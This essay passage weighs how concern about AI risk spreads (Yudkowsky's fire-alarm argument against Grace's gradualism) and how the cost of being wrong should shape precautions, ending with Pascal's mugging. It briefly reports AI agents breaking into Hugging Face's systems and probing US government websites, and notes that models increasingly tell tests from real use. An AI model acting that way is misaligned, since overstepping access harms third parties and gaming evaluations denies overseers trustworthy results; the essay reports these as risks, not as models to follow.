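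The fifth step is the weakest, because the lack of an alarm does not show that there is a fire. Yudkowsky borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien spaceship that will land in thirty years. People would start preparing at once, but they would know the aliens were coming, whereas the danger from AGI is disputed.

### How concern builds without an alarm

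Katja Grace (2021), who has run surveys of AI researchers, agreed with Yudkowsky that embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger. But she denied that they are waiting for an alarm or need one, and argued that even fire alarms don't work the way he described.

People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. One of them said afterwards, "I was looking for some sort of reaction from someone else." In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. These cases show only that alarms sometimes fail, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require them to work every time.

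Grace's account of why alarms succeed weakens his argument more. Alarms wake people who are asleep, and they make an unbearable noise. In a university dormitory, staff will insist that everyone leaves, so nobody has to look afraid. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to cite besides her own judgement. None of this requires everybody to change their minds at once, and most of it can happen gradually. For AI, Grace mentions a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something equally bad. A worried person can cite that figure without mentioning her own fears.

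People who set up a fire alarm decide in advance how much smoke should trigger it and what everyone should do when it rings. Grace notes that writing a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't make a person look frightened. If she is right, institutions could set similar thresholds and responses for AI, although they could choose a bad threshold as easily as a good one.

Grace thinks people usually respond to a possible danger in small steps. Someone mentions it casually, and if others take it seriously, the next person can sound a little more concerned. She and some colleagues once heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she quietly looked it up on her phone. She suspects that the jokes were a way of testing how concerned the group was, and that the more worried members relaxed when others kept joking.

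She also gives larger examples. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists worried about certain experiments. Despite opposition from colleagues, it grew into the Asilomar conference on how to do the work safely. Smaller groups had been investigating damage to the ozone layer for some time before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences led to bans on some of the chemicals that cause it. She doesn't find a single moment in either case when worrying became acceptable to everyone.

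These cases also did not settle whether gradual concern grows fast enough. Concern about covid-19 grew gradually too, while the virus was spreading around the world. A slow conversation may be good enough for a danger that develops over decades, but it could be far too slow for one that develops in months.

At least one past event looks rather like Yudkowsky's alarm. By 1957 Americans had read about the Soviet Union's atomic bomb, its hydrogen bomb and its test of a long-range missile, but most had not become very alarmed. In October the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik. An American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public was frightened. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Sputnik did get people to act together, but they responded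 by speeding up their own research. After an alarming event involving AI, a government might likewise decide that it needs to build more powerful systems before a rival does.

Grace also doubts that the smoke experiment shows a bias against caution. The groups who stayed were right that there was no fire, and perhaps people on their own worry too much. She lists many harmless actions that feel difficult in front of others, such as wearing a cape or leaving a room because hundred-dollar bills are falling outside the window. If people avoid doing anything unusual, the fear of looking frightened is only one example of a general pressure to conform. A friend told her that going without a mask among masked people felt as hard as wearing an unusually large one. So the same pressure can make people more or less cautious, depending on what everyone else is doing.

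### The cost of looking worried

Andrew Critch, a researcher who works on the risks of AI, has described this pressure among academics. In 2018 he drafted a paper on how AI research might reduce the risk of human extinction, with a section on psychological biases that could lead developers to misjudge the danger. A prospective co-author asked him to remove that section and later dropped out of the paper. Critch recalled that getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of the risk was "like pulling teeth" because they were afraid of looking weird. He said such struggles were a major reason he cut his academic post to about one day a week in 2022.

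This is one person's account, and the co-author gave a different reason for the request, that AI researchers would know too little about cognitive science. Fear of looking weird is hard to document because people seldom admit to it, and some of Critch's colleagues may simply have found the claim unconvincing. Still, the median answer of 5 per cent in the survey Grace cites suggests that many researchers privately took the possibility more seriously than they would have been willing to say in a paper.

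In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers. Critch wrote that at least some more people were now taking the problem seriously, and he published the section he had removed.

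A list of names directly counters pluralistic ignorance, because a researcher who thought she was alone in worrying can see that she is not. It is hard to say how much difference this list made, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and many people may have become worried after using it. The list also leaves out researchers who read the statement and disagreed, so it shows that concern had become respectable but not that most experts shared it.

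### When worry is what the group expects

Grace admits that fear of embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because people often announce their fears loudly and on little evidence. She suggests that they care mainly about criticism from their own community. Once a fear marks people as belonging to one side, supporters who express it gain their friends' approval and are mocked only by people whose opinions they already discount. Keeping quiet may even count against them. She thinks this happened with climate change and covid.

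The same thing can happen among people who worry about AI. Someone whose friends and employer all think the danger is severe may find it awkward to say it seems small to her. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that many people will give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone before them has given it. When one other person gave the right answer, participants found it much easier to do so too. A worried community, like a complacent one, therefore needs a few members who are willing to disagree.

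Agreement within a community is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. Suppose each expert who independently finds an argument convincing doubles the odds that it is sound. Ten such experts would multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of them agreed only because they trusted the tenth, the odds would only double. An outsider who hears ten people make the same claim should try to find out how many of them checked it. The same applies to ten sceptics who are all repeating one famous scientist.

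Commercial interests also make AI developers' statements harder to interpret. A company that warns its product could overpower humanity is also implying that the product is extremely capable, which may attract investors. It is therefore fair to ask Nick Szabo's question about who earns a living from a belief. But developers also have reasons to reassure customers and regulators, so their comforting statements call for caution too. Their conduct may be better evidence than their statements, especially when it costs them money.

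### Reactions to the events of 2026

The events of 2026 let us compare Yudkowsky's model with Grace's. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

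Insiders also spoke up. Employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

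Others saw no need to slow down. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

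Yudkowsky's fourth step holds up fairly well. The break-in was dramatic and public, yet it did not produce agreement that it was time to slow down. But embarrassment may have had little to do with this, since a president can believe that a danger is real and still think falling behind China would be worse.

Yudkowsky's prediction about the final years before AGI fits less well. He expected the heads of major research groups to dismiss fears of extinction as folly until the end. In 2026, the heads of two leading developers were able to call openly for a slower pace without seeming eccentric. Yudkowsky could reply that the end has not arrived yet, but then nobody can test this part of his prediction until it is too late to act on the result.

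Grace's model fits the sequence better, since a short pause came first, then public calls for restraint, then another pause. Each step may have made the next less embarrassing. But we would expect much the same sequence if the companies had ignored one another and responded only to new incidents. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what people in the companies privately believed before their colleagues spoke up. A letter from employees can reveal some of that, but not what the people who didn't sign were thinking.

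The pauses are also harder to dismiss as advertising than a warning would be, because delaying a model costs money. But they do not prove deep concern. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, less than a month before it paused again.

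## How should the cost of being wrong change what we do?

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026, they lost time and money whether or not the danger they feared was real. Every precaution involves some such loss, so the same probability of disaster can justify one precaution but not another. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how probable a disaster must be to justify a particular precaution.

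### The action threshold

Suppose a danger has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C, which people pay whether or not the danger is real, and it removes a share r of the risk. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, plus the cost C. So the precaution saves rpL on average, and it is worth taking when that exceeds C:

p > C / (rL)

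The right-hand side is the action threshold. If C is 1, r is 0.2 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of the danger at 1 per cent should take this precaution, because it saves 2 on average and costs 1.

Each precaution has its own threshold. Another measure against the same danger might cost 50 and remove half the risk, so its threshold would be 10 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the first measure is worth taking and the second is not. Two people can therefore agree about the probability and still disagree about whether to "take the danger seriously", because one is thinking of a research grant and the other of a ban.

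The share r is easy to forget when the possible loss is huge. Rabi's reply to Fermi mentioned only the probability and the loss. Whether secrecy was worthwhile also depended on how much of the risk it would remove, and it could not remove much once Joliot's team had refused to join. A precaution may also cause harm. If the measure costing 1 also had a one in a thousand chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000, its expected cost would be 2 and its threshold would double to 1 per cent.

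### Finding out first

At a probability of 0.3 per cent, the measure costing 1 is not worthwhile, since it would save only 0.6 on average. Suppose a study costing 0.05 would settle whether the danger is real. There is a 0.3 per cent chance that it would show a real danger, in which case people would take the measure, saving 200 at a cost of 1, for a gain of 199. The study's expected gain is 0.003 × 199 − 0.05, or about 0.55, so it is worth paying for even though there is a 99.7 per cent chance that it will find no danger.

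Real studies can give wrong results or finish late. The table shows how these errors and delays affect the expected gain, still at a probability of 0.3 per cent and a price of 0.05.

| Study | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Conclusive and on time | 0.55 |
| Detects 80% of real dangers, with false alarms in 5% of other cases | 0.38 |
| Conclusive, but half the time arrives too late to be of use | 0.25 |
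| Detects 60% of real dangers, with false alarms in 40% of other cases | −0.05 |

Paying for the last study would waste money because even an alarming result would raise the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.45 per cent. That is still below the threshold, so nobody would act differently whatever the study found.

Research can also be the better choice for someone who already thinks the precaution is worthwhile. At a probability of 1 per cent, acting immediately gains 1 on average, while commissioning the conclusive study first gains 1.94, because it usually avoids an unnecessary precaution. But if the study has more than about a 47 per cent chance of arriving too late, it is better to act at once. So people who say "we need more research" should be able to say which result would change their minds and roughly when they expect it.

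### May the stakes change what we believe?

Some philosophers have thought that the stakes may affect what people believe as well as what they do. In an 1877 essay the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts, and collects the insurance when it sinks with its passengers. Clifford thought the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He concluded that it is wrong for anyone ever to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

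William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, answered Clifford in 1896. Someone who follows Clifford's rule avoids some false beliefs but also misses some true ones, and James saw no reason why avoiding error should always come first. He allowed belief to go beyond the evidence when a choice is momentous, cannot be put off and cannot be settled by evidence. One of his examples was a man who refuses to believe that anyone likes him until he has proof, and who is so cold as a result that nobody does.

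James's example works because the belief helps to make itself true, whereas believing that a reactor will explode doesn't change the chance that it will. The shipowner could have thought his ship was probably sound and still paid for an inspection. Clifford himself said that it is often our duty to act on probabilities without believing, partly because acting can produce the evidence we lack.

There is also a practical reason to keep the stakes out of credences, which is that the formula already includes the size of the loss, so raising a credence because of it counts the loss twice. Suppose a man gives a danger a 0.2 per cent chance, then raises this to 1 per cent because the loss would be so terrible. He will now take the precaution with the 0.5 per cent threshold, even though it is not worth taking on his original estimate.

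### Can scientists leave the stakes to others?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid weighing the stakes. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project physicists had required before they tested the first atomic bomb. He also wondered whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

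This is the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighted by the harm each error would do. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, credits the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and report only probabilities. Suppose tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That conclusion might be probable enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey, but not for a doctor inoculating a child. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly, so on Jeffrey's view the scientist should give both the probability and let each decide whether it is high enough.

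Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who announces that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, and so still has to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks don't print a probability beside the laws of electromagnetism.

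Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* develops Rudner's answer with a case in which the judgement comes long before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats three different doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and compared them with undosed rats. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Many of the slides were evidently borderline. Calling doubtful tissue healthy risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while calling it cancerous risks burdensome and unnecessary regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides later helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

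Douglas seems right that scientists make some of these judgements before they have any probability to report. But pathologists could count the tumours twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one, and publish both figures. They would still have to choose the standards, but regulators could see how much the count depended on them. This openness matters because if scientists round a risk up to be safe without saying so, and a minister then adds her own safety margin, the policy will be more cautious than either of them intended.

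### Precautionary principles

Some people think a possible catastrophe calls for a stricter rule than expected value. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate any activity that might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Cass Sunstein objected that this rule forbids every option. It forbids nuclear power, which might cause a terrible accident, but it also forbids closing reactors and burning coal instead, because the smoke will kill people and the carbon dioxide might cause a climate disaster. The principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to one danger at a time.

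Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. Governments may take special measures against the worst outcomes even when nobody can reliably estimate their probability, but they must still consider what the measures cost and whether they would create other catastrophic risks. This version no longer forbids everything, though it leaves much to judgement because it doesn't specify how large a cost is acceptable when the probability is unknown.

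The statistician Abraham Wald had suggested an exact rule for cases without probabilities, called minimax, which is to choose the policy whose worst expected loss under any of the hypotheses is smallest. In the running example, the worst expected loss is 1,000 without the precaution and 800 plus the precaution's cost with it. Anyone following minimax would therefore take the precaution if it cost less than 200, even if the danger had a one in a billion chance of being real. Jeffrey thought that people who follow minimax as a general rule behave as if nature were out to get them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said there was no account of when. Sunstein's catastrophic principle is partly an attempt to provide one.

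### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that weighing outcomes by expected value can itself require almost unlimited precaution. He was writing about climate change, but the reasoning applies generally. Suppose that for every possible disaster there is another ten times as bad and a hundredth as probable. The larger disasters then add less and less to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. But if the larger disaster is always a tenth as probable, every disaster adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians say that a distribution in which extreme outcomes stay this likely has a fat tail.

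Weitzman showed that fat tails can arise simply because people have too little data to know how variable the climate is. He combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that losing a pound hurts more the poorer you are, without limit as income approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up almost everything to reduce the danger. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem, but he didn't recommend acting on it literally. He noted that any real calculation has to limit the loss, and that the answer depends heavily on the limit chosen.

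William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought Weitzman had made an important point about how people model extreme events. But he objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit. Those assumptions also imply that people would pay nearly everything they own to remove any chance of extinction, however tiny, and nobody does. Nordhaus's objection defeats the claim that the expected loss must be infinite, but it doesn't show that the loss is small. Extreme outcomes can still account for most of the expected harm even when that harm is finite.

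A similar assumption affects a recent calculation about AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled a choice about whether to build AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. They found that even a low probability of human extinction would justify large spending on safety, and that in some cases it would be better never to build such AI. But if the benefits of wealth can grow without limit, the gains from successful AI can outweigh the chance of extinction, which can make building it the better choice. Even then, large spending on safety remained worthwhile in their model. They conclude that the world now spends far too little on safety. That conclusion also requires more spending to reduce the risk so, in the terms used above, r must be well above zero and L must be enormous.

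### What a false alarm costs

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu similar to the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme stopped in December. The pandemic never came, but several hundred of the people vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

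The programme injured people and embarrassed the health officials who had urged everyone to take part, and both harms mattered more than the money spent. The original warning was reasonable, since nobody could rule out a pandemic. But some advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus showed signs of spreading. That would have cost nearly as much but avoided most of the harm, because the injections caused the injuries.

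Lost credibility belongs in C, though it is hard to quantify. If people act on a warning and nothing happens, fewer may respond to the next one, and later precautions would then remove less of the risk.

Precautions can also deprive people of benefits. If a rule delays a useful medicine by ten years, patients it would have saved die in the meantime, and few of their families will know that the rule was responsible. The same would be true of delays to any treatments that advanced AI might help discover. A delay is less serious than a permanent loss, except for people who die before the treatment arrives.

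Finally, precautions give some people power over others, and they may keep it after the danger has passed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers. Many were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made most of those permanent. Strict licensing of AI could similarly leave the strongest systems with a few companies or a single government. Leaving AI alone might concentrate power as well. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the computer scientist worries that companies could use AI to create monopolies and that politicians could use it to tighten their hold on office. Concentrated power can therefore count both as a harm a precaution causes and as part of the harm it is meant to prevent.

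### February 2020

Covid-19 is a case in which the warnings were right. Alexander (2020), in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, argued that most people's mistake in February 2020 was how they acted, and that their forecasts were excusable. The American stock market reached a record high on 12 February. On 20 February, by his account, a group of proven forecasters gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. He reasoned that journalists and officials could hardly be blamed for missing what the best forecasters had missed. But they could have asked experts how confident they were, and then considered what a 10 per cent chance of a devastating pandemic would justify.

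Alexander thought people treated the pandemic as unreal until somebody proved otherwise. He remembered hearing that there was no reason to panic because America had only ten cases. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Aaronson regretted not listening enough, in January and February, to worried people whose judgement he trusted, and not acting enough when he did listen.

Waiting was especially harmful because the virus spread so quickly. If cases double every four days, they grow about 180-fold in a month, and a measure that could have contained the outbreak at the start of the month may achieve very little by the end.

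Alexander's arithmetic is looser than it should be. He says that if experts had put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent, quarantine and social distancing would have been worthwhile for "a 10 or 20 percent chance of averting catastrophe". This confuses the chance of a catastrophe with the chance of averting one. If the risk is 10 per cent and the measures remove half of it, they have a 5 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. He makes the same mistake about masks, treating an 80 per cent chance that they work as an 80 per cent chance of stopping the pandemic.

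The slip makes little difference for masks, which are cheap, but it could for lockdowns. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra masks and tests cost 0.1 per cent of what the pandemic would cost and remove 5 per cent of the risk. They are then worth buying if the chance of a pandemic is above 2 per cent, so even the forecasters' 3 per cent would have justified them. If closing most workplaces for two months costs 5 per cent of what the pandemic would cost and removes 30 per cent of the risk, the threshold is about 17 per cent, which falls between Alexander's 10 and 20. "We should have acted" is therefore much easier to defend for some measures than for others. The 3 per cent also referred to cases within one month, and the chance of a severe pandemic at any time that year must have been higher.

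According to Alexander, health officials advised against masks because few good trials had tested them. He thinks doctors are right to demand such trials for drugs, since treatments that looked sensible have killed people. But wrongly recommending masks does far less harm than wrongly approving a drug, so by Rudner's reasoning, recommending masks should require less evidence. The officials seem to have applied the standard of proof for drugs to masks.

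Alexander also discusses a warning that didn't come true. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, later one of the first prominent writers to urge Americans to prepare for covid, warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of up to a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that the epidemic might be terrible and that people should prepare. That is reasonable, but the same defence would cover someone who raises the alarm about every outbreak. We can tell the two apart by asking people who raise alarms for a probability, as Alexander does with experts who offer reassurance.

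The journalist Kelsey Piper came close to this on 6 February. She wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and soon afterwards advised readers to stock up on food and supplies. Her advice was good even though her best guess was wrong. A forecaster named Liptay, quoted by UnHerd, described the general lesson as preparing for the "95% outcome", a future so bad that only one in twenty would be worse, rather than the "50% outcome". This is a useful habit of thought, but a government can't use it to decide how far to go without knowing the cost of the preparations.

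### The evidence dilemma

AI policy raises the same question of timing, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report, the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, makes no policy recommendations. It came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the break-in at Hugging Face.

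In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can stop governments from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch. In the 1960s, opponents of tobacco regulation called for more evidence in much the same words that opponents of AI regulation use today.

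The resemblance to the tobacco debate is a reason to check who is speaking, but it isn't an argument about AI, since people also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be imaginary. Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, and note that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article didn't disclose. But Bommasani's group asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, which have a large C and therefore a high threshold.

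The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that help governments identify and study risks. Making a company report its accidents is a small burden compared with banning a product, and the reports are useful even if they show that the fears were exaggerated. Such reporting is an inexpensive study of the kind in the table above, and it can be worthwhile at probabilities far too low to justify a ban. The remaining objection is that reporting rules are still a burden and might grow into heavier regulation that nobody has justified.

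A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sorts risks by urgency. It accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It therefore proposes preparing for some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the AI abilities they would require. This is sensible if the evidence arrives in time. The paper predicts that it will, provided safety research speeds up in parallel, but that forecast could be wrong.

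*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments take a similar approach, which it calls adaptive governance. They should act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise the rules. Several AI developers have also made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, promising to add specific protections if their models reach specific levels of ability. Such a promise requires little of a developer until tests show that a model has reached the level, so a developer can make it even while thinking the danger unlikely.

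All these plans depend on the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. If a test never raises a false alarm but misses half of the real dangers, a clean result roughly halves the probability of danger. A developer whose initial estimate was 2 per cent should still put the probability at about 1 per cent, and should keep any precaution with a threshold of 0.5 per cent.

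## When is a probability too small to act on?

Under the rule p > C/(rL), the probability needed to justify a precaution approaches zero as the possible loss L grows. If the loss is large enough, even a one in a trillion trillion chance of it justifies almost any sacrifice. Most people feel that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but philosophers have found it hard to explain the mistake.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

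In the seventeenth century the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should try to believe in him. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness, which Pascal took to be infinitely valuable. A billionth of infinity is still infinite, so even a tiny chance of heaven outweighs every earthly pleasure a believer might give up.

Critics of Pascal's wager can attribute its problems to the infinite payoff. Many gods are possible, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and if their rewards are all infinite, they arguably cancel out. Infinite payoffs also make a large chance of heaven worth no more than a small one, as Tarsney (2019) notes in *Exceeding Expectations*. Going to church every week would then be no better than tossing a coin once to decide whether to go.

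Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. A fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger again. Yudkowsky assumed that a claim's starting probability depends on the length of its description, a common way of making Occam's razor precise. An extra arrow barely lengthens the threat, so it lowers the probability far less than it raises the number of victims. He worried that an AI might follow this calculation literally where a person would laugh. He had no solution, but wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

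*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. Pascal's wallet holds ten livres, worth one happy day to him. An unarmed mugger offers to bring back 2,000 times the money tomorrow if Pascal hands it over, and Pascal replies that so large a repayment is much less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 happy days, minus the one his wallet is worth, so Pascal gives him the wallet.

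Pascal lost the argument when he gave the same probability to every promise the mugger might make, however large. The mugger then only had to promise more. It also mattered that Pascal put no limit on how valuable extra happy days could be.

This makes Pascal a fanatic in the decision-theory sense. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good, however tiny, is better than a certain modest good if the uncertain good is large enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, anyone who maximises expected value is a fanatic if value has no limit, and so are followers of some theories that allow for risk aversion.

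Donors to charity can face the same choice. Bostrom has estimated that a future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A one in 10³⁰ chance of securing that future would be worth 10²² lives on average, far more than the number of people now alive. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour imagines a mugger who asks for a pint of beer in a pub and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

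### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

The simplest way for Pascal to justify refusing the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended this idea. One traditional argument for maximising expected value is that it almost certainly pays off over an endless series of gambles, but a lifetime allows only a limited number. If Pascal took a new gamble at the mugger's odds every second for eighty years, his chance of ever winning would be about one in four million. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* also argues that some probabilities are so small that they violate an assumption behind the standard theory, though it concedes that the cut-off remains a bit arbitrary.

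A worse difficulty is the partition problem. Whether a probability falls below the threshold depends on how people divide up the possibilities. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk per century of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Someone with a threshold of one in a billion must take the risk seriously when she considers the century, but may ignore it when she considers any single minute.

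She could make the same mistake with places. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the Earth. The chance that it will hit any particular square kilometre is about 1 in 500 billion, so she could rule out each square kilometre in turn and conclude that the asteroid will miss.

The obvious fix is to add up small risks before applying the threshold, but it is hard to know which risks to include. Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing catastrophic risks, roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. Doing this once a day for eighty years would carry about a one in five risk of serious injury, so the threshold should apply to the habit rather than to each crossing. But millions of other pedestrians also take risks when they cross roads, and the threshold view gives no rule for whose risks to count together.

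Rounding down to zero has other odd results. Suppose two medicines are equally good, except that one also has a one in a trillion chance of preventing all cancer, at no extra cost. Someone who ignored that chance would have no reason to choose that medicine over the other. More refined versions of the view are open to money pumps, in which a person accepts a series of trades that each look reasonable but together leave them certainly worse off.

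### Putting a limit on value

Pascal could also keep multiplying probability by value but deny that value can grow without limit. This is natural for money. Most people would prefer $1 million to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque, because after the first few billion dollars more money would hardly improve their lives.

To apply this to lives, suppose the value of saving n people is n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving one person is then worth about a millionth, saving a million is worth a half, and saving any number is worth less than 1. If a mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping a promise, even the largest promise has an expected value below 10⁻¹⁶, which is less than a ten-billionth of the value of saving one person. A donor with enough money to save one person should therefore spend it on that instead of giving it to the mugger.

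On this scale, however, saving 99 million people is worth 0.99, so a 50 per cent chance of saving them beats a 49.5 per cent chance of saving everyone on Earth. A higher limit would only move the problem to larger numbers. It is also hard to see why a person's life should matter less because somebody has already saved others. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially doubtful about a limit on how bad things can be, since extra years of a miserable life don't seem to get any less bad.

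### Doubting larger promises more

Pascal became more doubtful as the mugger promised more money, and he could have reasoned the same way about magic. The EA Forum page describes a rule, sometimes called a leverage penalty, that sets the prior probability that someone can affect 10ⁿ people at roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. The expected number of people affected is then about one whatever number the mugger names, so naming a bigger number doesn't help him. Whether to give him five dollars still depends on how likely he is to keep his promise.

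The rule has some justification beyond convenience. Only a few people in a large population can decide everyone else's fate, so a person picked at random is unlikely to be one of them.

But some people do hold that position, and the penalty makes it hard for them to find out. A woman who starts with a 1 in 10 billion chance of being able to affect ten billion people needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten billion to reach an even chance. A head of government could plausibly get that much evidence from her daily work. If she could instead affect 10⁵² people, she would have to disbelieve it despite almost any evidence, because the chance that she was dreaming or that someone was deceiving her would be far greater than 1 in 10⁵².

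Yudkowsky had a similar worry about a related rule, which lowers the probability of any hypothesis that would take an enormous computation to simulate. He called it a hack that solves the problem, but asked, "is it true?" The rule would favour the hypothesis that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because real galaxies would take far more computation to simulate.

### Tarsney's alternative

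Tarsney replaces expected value with stochastic dominance as the basic rule. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50 per cent chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so it dominates. Under Tarsney's rule, a choice is irrational only if some alternative dominates it.

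By itself, a dominance rule permits almost anything. For example, a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid that death.

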